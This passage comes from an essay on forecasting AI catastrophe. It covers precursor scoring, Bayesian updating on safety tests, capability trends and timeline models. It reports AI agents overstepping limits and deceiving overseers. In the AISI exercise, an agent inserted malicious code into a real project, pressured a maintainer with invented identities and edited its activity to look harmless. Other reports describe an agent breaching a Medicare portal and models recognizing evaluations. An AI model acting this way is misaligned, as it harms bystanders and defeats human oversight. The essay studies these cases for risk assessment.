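A forecaster would estimate α from the losses. With n losses above the threshold x₀, the standard estimate is n / Σ ln(xᵢ/x₀), with a standard error of about α/√n. Five years of the imagined record would supply 50 losses. If they gave an α of 0.85, the 95% range for α would run from about 0.61 to 1.09, and the average wait for a $100 billion loss could be anything from 29 to 2,200 years. The real record is much less informative. Most entries in the AI Incident Database give no sum of money. The sums in Atherton's list run from about $2,000, which a man in India lost to a cloned voice, to $75 million in proceeds across several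 scam networks, which is less than a thousandth of $100 billion.

More data would not cure a deeper problem. The method assumes that a large event is a small one that went further. This is reasonable for earthquakes, since small and large ones alike come from rock slipping along a fault. AI incidents are mostly a different kind of thing from the catastrophes that worry people like Hubinger. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which classifies the entries in the AI Incident Database, tags 51% of them as intentional and only 2% as happening before a system's release. Within its category for malicious use, 329 of 426 incidents are fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. No number of voice-cloning scams adds up to an AI system that escapes human control. That kind of catastrophe would need a term of its own:

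total rate = N(x) + λ,

where λ is the yearly rate of catastrophes that work by a mechanism absent from the small events. Thousands of scams could fix N(x) precisely and leave λ unknown. The only direct evidence about λ is AI's short record without such a catastrophe, and that is weak evidence.

The curve can also overstate the danger. Scammers may run out of victims, or banks may add checks, long before losses reach $100 billion.

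The small events most useful for forecasting loss of control are therefore those that involve the same mechanism, such as an AI agent acting against people without anyone instructing it to. Several such events became public in 2026.

### How close a near miss came

In 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set up a program to learn from near misses. It scores events at nuclear power plants by how close each came to damaging a reactor's core.

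1. Take a model of the plant that lists the sequences of failures leading to core damage, with a probability for each failure.
2. Mark the equipment that failed in the actual event as failed, and leave everything else at its usual probability of failure.
3. Calculate the chance that enough of the remaining equipment would also have failed to damage the core.

The commission treats an event as a precursor if the chance that it would lead to core damage is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if that chance is at least one in a thousand. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold back the pressure. The core was not damaged, but the commission put the chance of core damage at about 6 in 1,000.

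Adding up the scores and dividing by years of operation gives an estimated accident rate. The first such study, *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (Minarick and Kukielka, 1982), scored events from 1969 to 1979 and estimated 1.7 to 4.5 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years. The main theoretical study, from 1975, had estimated about one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, so near misses can reveal much that a design analysis leaves out.

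The best-documented candidate for a similar score in AI comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how, in July 2026, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project during a security exercise. The agent invented several identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. A member of the public who suspected the code opened it in an isolated environment, and AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic and shut the runs down within an hour. AISI has found no resulting harm, but judges that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

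An analyst would score this event by estimating how likely the remaining barriers were to fail. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the code had a 1 in 10 chance of being accepted by a maintainer, accepted code of this kind had a 1 in 20 chance of spreading widely before discovery, and code that spread widely had a 1 in 1,000 chance of costing more than $100 billion. The score would be 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.001, or 5 in a million, and 20 such events a year would imply a rate of 1 in 10,000 a year. A nuclear analyst can look up how often a type of valve sticks, but there are no comparable records of how often maintainers approve malicious code from a persistent AI agent. If each of the three guesses could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the score could be 27 times too high or too low.

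The arithmetic is also less reliable for agents than for valves, because agents can hide what they have done and keep trying. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. Later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind. If a barrier has a 90% chance of stopping each attempt, an agent that makes 20 independent attempts has an 88% chance of getting through at least once.

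OpenAI's cases would be harder to score. According to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026), the company had published 19 cases of misbehavior by its agents by mid-October, most of them from May or June. In June, one of its agents breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government did not learn of this until September, and that the prime minister called the direct effects minor. Unlike in the July case, the outer barrier failed. A score would depend on what could still have prevented serious harm, including the chance that the agent would not go on to alter or release records, and nobody knows how often agents with such access would do so.

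Missing cases are another difficulty. American nuclear plants must report events above set thresholds, whereas AI companies largely decide what to look for and what to publish. In another study, AISI looked for cheating in tests and treated its counts as lower bounds because its monitor may overlook some attempts. When a configuration error made a task impossible, one model in that study ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's test infrastructure.

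Such scores could still rank incidents and show whether they are getting closer to serious harm over time. They are better suited to a threshold such as $100 billion in damage, where an analyst can at least list the steps leading to it, than to an existential catastrophe, where specialists disagree about what the steps would be.

### What the July test measured

The July incident was also a test result. Safety tests mostly work as tripwires, meaning that a developer commits in advance to certain precautions if a model shows a given dangerous ability. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) observes that this arrangement doesn't require anyone to predict when the model will reach that point. Using a test to revise a probability is harder, because the meaning of the result depends on the details of the test.

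AISI ran its exercise 122 times with seven models. Each agent had to solve a security challenge, such as retrieving a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers left internet access on so that agents could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous activity. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the company's model, Mythos 5, took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35 runs.

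The 21% is a poor guide to how often Mythos 5 would do such things in ordinary work. With only 43 runs, the underlying rate could be anywhere between about 11% and 35% from chance alone, and the true uncertainty is wider because some agents built on the work of others. The task was also unusual. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules, which may have pushed it toward breaking them, although agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions.

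The chance of harm from a released model is the chance that it attempts something harmful multiplied by the chance that every remaining safeguard fails. AISI tested the model without filters, so its result bears mainly on the first factor. Applying the 21% to a product with its filters on would assume that the filters never work. For Mythos 5 itself, however, testing without filters was more realistic than it sounds. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic offers the model only by invitation, for defensive security work, and without the classifiers in its public counterpart, Fable 5.

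It is harder to tell whether the agent knew that its targets were real. During the run, Mythos 5 referred to them as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility by replaying the run from just before the agent submitted the malicious code. They edited the model's summary of its work so far and let it continue in a simulation with no internet access. The edits inserted up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise.

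After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually acknowledged, when asked directly, that an attack would be out of scope and harmful. But it still attacked in every sample, even with all 16 edits in place. When the researchers also added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Ignorance therefore explains little of the behavior. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect motivated reasoning, in which the model settles on a bad argument that its plan is acceptable. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding tools, though many human programmers keep such files.

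Six of the seven models compared often attacked in circumstances where, if asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. The seventh, the newer Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. It also remarked more often in its reasoning that it might be undergoing a safety evaluation, so its good result is hard to interpret.

### How far a result should move an estimate

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence. It is how much more probable an observation is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule then gives

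odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio.

Let H be the hypothesis that current training methods produce agents that will harm bystanders when this helps with a task. Suppose a forecaster gives H a 10% probability, which is odds of 1 to 9. She thinks a new model has an 80% chance of failing a certain test if H is true. If H is false, she thinks it still has a 20% chance of failing, perhaps because of confusing instructions.

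- **If the model fails,** the likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. The odds become 4 to 9, and the probability of H rises to 31%.
- **If the model passes,** the ratio is 0.2 / 0.8 = 1/4. The odds become 1 to 36, and the probability falls to 2.7%.

Her probability of catastrophe changes less than this, because H is only one of the things it depends on. Suppose she puts the chance of a catastrophe in some period at 20% if H is true and 1% if it is false. Before the test, her overall probability of catastrophe is 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 1% = 2.9%. A failure raises it to 6.8%, and a pass lowers it to 1.5%.

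She also shouldn't count every failed run as independent evidence. Nine independent failures, each with a ratio of 4, would multiply the odds by more than 260,000. But nine runs of the same model on the same task probably share a cause, so after the first failure the others add little evidence for H.

Even a dramatic failure may not reduce disagreement about AI. Someone who expects AI to escape human control and someone who expects it to remain manageable might both have predicted that agents would misbehave in some tests by 2026. The misbehavior then has a likelihood ratio close to 1 between the two views, so it gives little reason to favor either. It should most change the views of people who had thought it unlikely. AISI admits that it did not anticipate how far the agents would go.

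The calculation is more complicated if models can recognize tests. Suppose models always behave well when they recognize a test, and recognize tests equally often whether or not H is true. With the same starting figures, the probability of H changes as follows.

| Share of tests recognized | Probability of H after a pass | Probability of H after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7% | 31% |
| Half | 6.9% | 31% |
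| Nine in ten | 9.4% | 31% |

As the chance that a model recognizes the test rises, a pass provides almost no evidence, since nearly every model would pass. Under these assumptions, a failure remains equally strong evidence, because only a model that did not notice the test can fail it. But failures also become rare. If the chance of recognition is nine in ten, a model would fail only 8% of the time even if H were true.

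Recognizing a test can also make a failure weaker evidence, because a model may behave worse when it thinks nothing is real. Suppose that, for this reason, a model would fail 60% of the time even if H were false. The ratio drops to 0.8 / 0.6, or 1.3, and a failure raises the probability of H only from 10% to 13%. In the replays, however, Mythos 5 continued to attack after receiving strong evidence that its target was real. This makes innocent confusion a less likely explanation for the July failure, which therefore deserves a ratio nearer to 4. Some doubt remains because the replays were themselves simulations, and GPT-6 Astra recognized this so often that Järviniemi and colleagues excluded it from this part of their work. They still advise evaluators to take bad behavior seriously when a model describes its surroundings as simulated, because some models also say this in real use.

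All of this evidence depends on someone noticing what agents do. Developers commonly use one AI system to monitor another's actions and written reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. Motivated reasoning also makes monitoring harder, because a monitor may accept a plausible excuse.

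Weaker monitoring is less likely to stop serious incidents or record minor ones. If monitors went from catching 80% of misbehavior to catching 40%, recorded near misses would halve even if agents misbehaved as often as before. A forecaster who took the drop as evidence of less misbehavior would lower her estimate of the risk while one of the main safeguards was failing.

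## Trends in AI capability and research speed

An AI agent's abilities limit the damage it can do if it evades its monitors. Researchers measure those abilities every few months, so forecasters have far more data on them than on catastrophes or near misses. These data mainly help forecasters estimate when AI systems will be able to do a given kind of work.

### Time horizons

The best-known measure is the time horizon, which comes from Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs, not how long the AI runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method.

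1. **Time people on the tasks.** METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete each task as fast as they can. The geometric mean of their successful times is the task's length. If METR has no reliable times for a task, experts estimate its length.
2. **Run the model.** METR gives the model tools and has it attempt each task about six times. A program marks each attempt as a pass or a failure, and reviewers check for cheating.
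3. **Fit a curve of success against task length.** The curve is logistic: it starts near 100% for very short tasks and falls toward zero for very long ones.
4. **Read off the horizons.** The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

The curve has the formula

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where p is the chance of success on a task of length t. The fit picks the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. Setting p to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β). If β is 1, this is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and if β is 0.5 it is only a sixteenth. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of little more than one hour.

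METR measures time horizons on self-contained tasks that a program can score, so a 12-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do any 12-hour job. The people METR times are also new to each task, so their speed is closer to a new hire's than to that of someone who knows the project. METR found that agents do worse on messier work, and it expects horizons in other fields to differ by several orders of magnitude.

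METR's first results, in March 2025, showed the 50% horizon of the best models doubling about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated 14 models. *Time Horizon 1.1* reports that the doubling time for the whole period stayed at 196 days, but for models released since 2023 it fell from 165 days to 131, with an interval of 107 to 161. For models released since 2024, it fell to 89 days. The choice of period greatly affects the implied growth in horizons, which is 3.6-fold a year with a doubling time of 196 days, 6.9-fold with 131 days and 17-fold with 89 days.

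Much of the revision came from enlarging the task set rather than from new models. The larger set lowered the horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend between them steeper.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Upper limit ÷ lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 4 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | 3 |
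| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 12 |

The interval for Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. At one doubling every 131 days, the interval spans about 16 months of progress.

The interval is wide because METR has few long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 are expected to take a person eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for just five of those. No task is longer than 30 hours. Estimating the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50% requires many failures as well as successes. When a model passes nearly every task, the estimate depends mostly on a few tasks and the assumed shape of the curve.

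A later METR analysis showed how sensitive the result had become. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the horizon of Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to about 7, mainly because the model had done very well on a few public machine learning tasks. In another check, the analyst counted all the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes. This improved the model's record but lowered its horizon to 9 hours, because without those failures the fitted curve was steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

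The human times are uncertain too. About 80% of the expert estimates fall within a factor of four of a task's true length. Many of the tasks that appear longest are therefore probably shorter than estimated, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. The analysis suggests that correcting for this could lower those horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

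When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes new results that METR released in November, which include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially but that models remain weaker where success depends on judgment. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. A trend fitted to tasks that a program can score may therefore rise much faster than the abilities needed to direct research.

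### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark is a standard test, and most benchmarks are informative only for a few years, until the best models score close to 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organization Epoch AI, joins many of them into one scale. It gives each model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a steepness α, and chooses these numbers so that the formula

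expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_b (C_m − D_b)))

comes as close as possible to the real scores. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Models need not all take the same tests. If some models have taken both an old test and a new one, their scores show how much harder the new one is.

METR's curve has the same form, with the logarithm of the horizon as the capability and the logarithm of the task's length as the difficulty. METR gets its difficulties from human working times, whereas the ECI's are estimated from the scores of AI models. ECI points therefore have no natural unit. A ten-point rise means that models do better on the tests, but it cannot be converted into hours of work or degrees of danger.

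ECI growth roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, when companies introduced reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Developers train them with reinforcement learning (RL), trial and error in which successful attempts earn a reward. Epoch AI found a similar acceleration in METR's horizons and in an index of mathematical ability, but not in a fourth measure, based on a coding test that allows only five submissions and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent RL training has not focused on such restricted conditions. If so, the three measures that showed the acceleration are not fully independent evidence of a general one, because they all rely heavily on the kinds of task that developers now train for.

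### Pretraining loss

Loss is a measure that does not depend on reinforcement learning (RL). In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. The loss is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

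In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to these losses. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, about seven times as fast. With loss in natural logarithms, the typical probability a model assigns to the correct token rises by about 2% a year at the earlier rate and 17% at the later one. Standard scaling laws predict a slowdown, because each further reduction in loss takes a larger increase in computing power.

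The factor of seven does not mean that AI capability is improving seven times as fast. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the difference due to RL. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's loss curve and noted that loss leaves out everything a model learns from RL. The ECI shows no break in early 2026 to match the one in OpenAI's loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation for this mismatch, which is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

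The break may also be temporary. The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to enlarge its pretraining runs for two years, solved the problem around March 2026, and then benefited all at once from two years of research and unused computing power. If gw is right, the early trend was slow because of OpenAI's difficulties, and the steeper later trend is a catch-up that should flatten. Loss continuing to fall at the new rate through 2027 would be evidence against this explanation.

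### METR's assessment of Anthropic

If AI speeds up AI research, every other trend could become steeper, and straight-line extrapolations would then give dates that are too late. The most detailed outside evidence on this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the assessment's findings in full.

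METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October. They interviewed around 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models. The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which includes its unreleased models.

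METR found that this index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4, which METR says may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others are. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

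METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled and the contributions are additive, Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause, though it thinks factors other than AI contributed in late 2025. It also found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

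Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. It said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capability and safety work.

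Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's, though its public wording suggested otherwise. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in that version.

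The cause of the acceleration is more open to dispute than its existence. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, by a pseudonymous writer, observes that OpenAI's ECI scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so the two doublings don't add up to a fourfold speedup at the industry's frontier. Nobody attributed OpenAI's speedup to coding agents, which were too weak at the time. Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale RL a year later than OpenAI. This would also help explain the 1.4 figure, because including OpenAI's models makes the earlier period look faster.

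The index may also reflect a one-time jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that such a jump fits well if growth also became 1.63 times as fast. A jump permanently raises the level of ability but does not speed up later growth, so a forecaster who projects a 1.9-fold speedup when the lasting speedup is 1.63-fold will expect later abilities too soon.

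METR's 80% figure rests partly on its judgment of evidence that readers cannot see. The public data are stronger evidence of an acceleration at Anthropic than of AI being its main cause.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete, without help, the tasks that its researchers give them. For research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Success varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but at only 25% of complex coding tasks for the systems that run finished models.

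These numbers imply a 50% horizon of a few hours at most, well short of what METR's tasks had suggested for Opus 4.6 eight months earlier. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds that at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's data and the ECI are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observes internally and 41 times as long as Google's. Real research is messier than a test, so forecasters of research automation should start from a much shorter horizon than METR's graph shows.

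It is less clear whether the real-world horizon is also growing more slowly. Between March and October, the success rate at OpenAI rose from 23% to 46%, which multiplied the odds of success by 2.9. On METR's curve with β equal to 1, the horizon would have grown by the same factor, doubling about every 140 days. Naam, who compares June with October at the 80% level, finds much slower growth than the extrapolations predict. Researchers' choices about which tasks to give agents affect both comparisons. If they choose harder tasks as the agents improve, the success rate will understate progress.

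Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it saw no significant speed-up in its AI progress. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

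In an interview published on November 29, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). His claim need not contradict the October report. If each new advance is harder to find than the last, AI assistance could keep progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed.

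AI can also transform some of a lab's work and barely change its overall pace. Uplift is the factor by which AI assistance raises the speed or success of some human activity. If a share s of the work gets an uplift in speed of u and the rest gets none, the whole project speeds up by

1 / (1 − s + s/u).

Suppose AI makes programming ten times as fast. If programming is half of the work, the project moves 1.8 times as fast, and if it is a fifth, only 1.2 times. If AI doesn't help with half of the work, the project can't move more than twice as fast, however much AI speeds up the other half. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) notes that overall progress probably won't keep up with its measures of coding and experiments. Increases in code and experiments are therefore weak evidence of faster progress, and the growth of a capability index is better evidence. On that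 measure, Anthropic's data show an acceleration and Google DeepMind's do not, at least up to October.

### From abilities to danger

Capability trends are good evidence about when AI will be able to do longer and harder technical work. METR's time horizon has grown exponentially for more than six years, so a forecaster who expects the growth to stop soon needs a specific reason. The pace of growth is still uncertain enough that any date derived from the trend could be off by years.

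To get from such a date to a date of danger, a forecaster must decide which level of ability is dangerous, and the curves don't show this. Suppose one person thinks the danger begins when AI can do a month of skilled work (about 167 hours), and another thinks it begins at a year (about 2,000 hours). These thresholds are 3.6 doublings apart, so the two people's dates differ by about 15 months if the horizon doubles every 131 days, and by nearly two years if it doubles every 196 days. A third person might think danger depends on strategic judgment or skill at deception, which METR's horizon doesn't measure.

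Writing down a threshold in advance does not settle whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who read the later evidence as showing that Anthropic had crossed it.

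The trends also don't show how likely a catastrophe is once AI reaches the dangerous level. Two forecasters who accept the same trend and threshold can still put that chance at 1% and 50%, because they disagree about whether training will give AI systems safe aims and whether safeguards will hold. The speed of progress affects the chance somewhat, since faster progress leaves less time to prepare. For example, the median LEAP forecast of the probability that more than a tenth of humanity dies by 2100 is five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. Capability data can help a forecaster judge which of these two scenarios is more accurate, but estimating the probability of catastrophe in each requires other evidence.

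## Models that turn trends into dates

To get a date from a capability trend, a forecaster has to decide what level of the trend corresponds to the ability in question. Formal models base that level on an outside reference, such as the human brain or the productivity of programmers. They can also let progress slow as money runs short or accelerate as AI speeds up its own development.

### Biological anchors

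Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, published the landmark early model in 2020. Her report, usually called "biological anchors", used four steps to estimate when AGI would arrive.

1. Estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI comparable to a human brain.
2. Project how much computation developers will be able to afford each year.
3. Allow for algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same ability with less computation. The amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the methods is the effective compute.
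4. Find the year in which affordable effective compute reaches the requirement.

The most advanced model of the time, GPT-3, had taken about 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. Cotra's median date for AGI was 2050.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judges that Cotra's premises were impressively correct and her conclusion twenty years too late. This verdict rests on what forecasters expect now, because AGI has no agreed arrival date. According to the retrospective, as quoted by a commenter under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Cotra came close on spending and the price of computing but assumed that algorithms would become 30% more efficient each year, when the real figure was about 200%. Her 30% figure came mainly from one paper, which studied a single task.

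The forecast date depends heavily on how fast algorithms are assumed to improve. Suppose, for illustration, that AGI needs 10¹² times the effective compute of 2020, and that training compute doubles every year. If algorithms improve by 30% a year, effective compute grows 2.6-fold a year and reaches the requirement in 29 years, around 2049. If they improve by 200% a year, effective compute grows sixfold a year and reaches it in 15 years, around 2035.

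Tom Davidson's later model also included the automation of AI research by AI. It gave 2040 when he built it. With newer data on computing and algorithms, it gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025).

### The AI Futures Model

That post introduced the AI Futures Model, the forecasting model that now gets the most attention. It comes from the AI Futures Project, a group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. The group's members include Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead. The model keeps Cotra's effective compute but replaces her comparisons to the brain with evidence about what AI systems can do, and it centers on a feedback loop.

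1. Human programmers and AI agents together supply coding labor. The returns to adding more of it in parallel diminish, so by default a hundredfold increase counts as only a tenfold one.
2. Coding labor and computing power together produce experiments. More of one helps less if the other stays fixed.
3. Research taste, which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them, sets the value of each experiment. By default, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile gets 3.7 times as much from an experiment as a median one.
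4. The resulting research effort makes algorithms more efficient, though each gain is harder to find than the last.
5. More efficient algorithms and more computing power raise effective compute. This improves AI's coding and research taste, and the loop begins again.

The loop passes three main milestones. An Automated Coder is an AI good enough that a leading lab would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher is an AI good enough that a lab would prefer having only automated researchers to having the best human team working without AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all mental tasks.

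The group gives each uncertain parameter a range of values, then runs the model many times with values drawn at random from those ranges. Each run produces an arrival date, and the spread of those dates is the forecast. Only some of the parameters are based on data, and the post calls the others "intuitive guesses".

The model's structure matters as much as its inputs. The version published with *AI 2027* gave medians of 2027 to 2028 for a milestone slightly stronger than the Automated Coder. The December 2025 version gave 2032, mainly because the group changed how it modeled the automation of research, and less because of new evidence.

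### Three anchors

Nobody has built an Automated Coder, so the model needs an outside clue, or anchor, to estimate how much effective compute one would take. Until August 2026, the anchor was METR's time horizon. With that anchor, the forecaster guesses how long a time horizon an Automated Coder would have and extends the trend until it reaches that length.

The guess about the required horizon is hard to defend. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo cut the horizon, at 80% success, from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes 1.6 doublings, or more than six months at his doubling time of four months. Together with three other changes, including a faster doubling time, the cut moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

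The shape of the trend causes an even larger problem. If every doubling takes four months, ten doublings take 40 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, ten doublings take 26 months, and the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. The group favors the second kind of curve because it expects AI to eventually outperform people at tasks of any length. But a few years of data cannot show whether doublings are getting easier. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing only the parameter for how doubling times change could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's tests can do little to settle this because the strongest models now pass nearly all the tasks, as METR's *Progress Report* (2026) acknowledges.

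The group accepted both objections in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026), which lists them as "huge weaknesses" and adds two more anchors.

They prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading labs. The uplift an Automated Coder would provide is easier to estimate than its time horizon, but today's uplift is hard to measure. A METR trial that randomly assigned tasks to be done with or without AI found a speedup of 1.04 to 1.2 times. This is probably too low, because some developers declined to join the trial or kept back tasks they expected AI to speed up. Anthropic employees asked in April 2026 gave estimates with a geometric mean of four, which is probably too high because people tend to overrate how much a tool helps them.

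The remaining anchor is revenue. The leading AI company's annual revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI, so the forecaster extends this relationship to the revenue a company with an Automated Coder might earn. No one knows what that revenue would be. Revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company devotes to customers, neither of which measures ability.

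With Kokotajlo's parameters, all three anchors gave similar dates, which he found striking because he had guessed the parameters without working out the results. This agreement is modest support for his forecast, because although the anchors use different data, he chose the parameters for all three, and all three feed into the same model of how fast effective compute grows. Lifland and colleagues concede that they may have been unconsciously biased toward their existing views.

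The three authors share a model, but their August forecasts for the Automated Coder differ by years. The forecasts include each author's personal adjustments to the model's output.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

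### The uplift calculation

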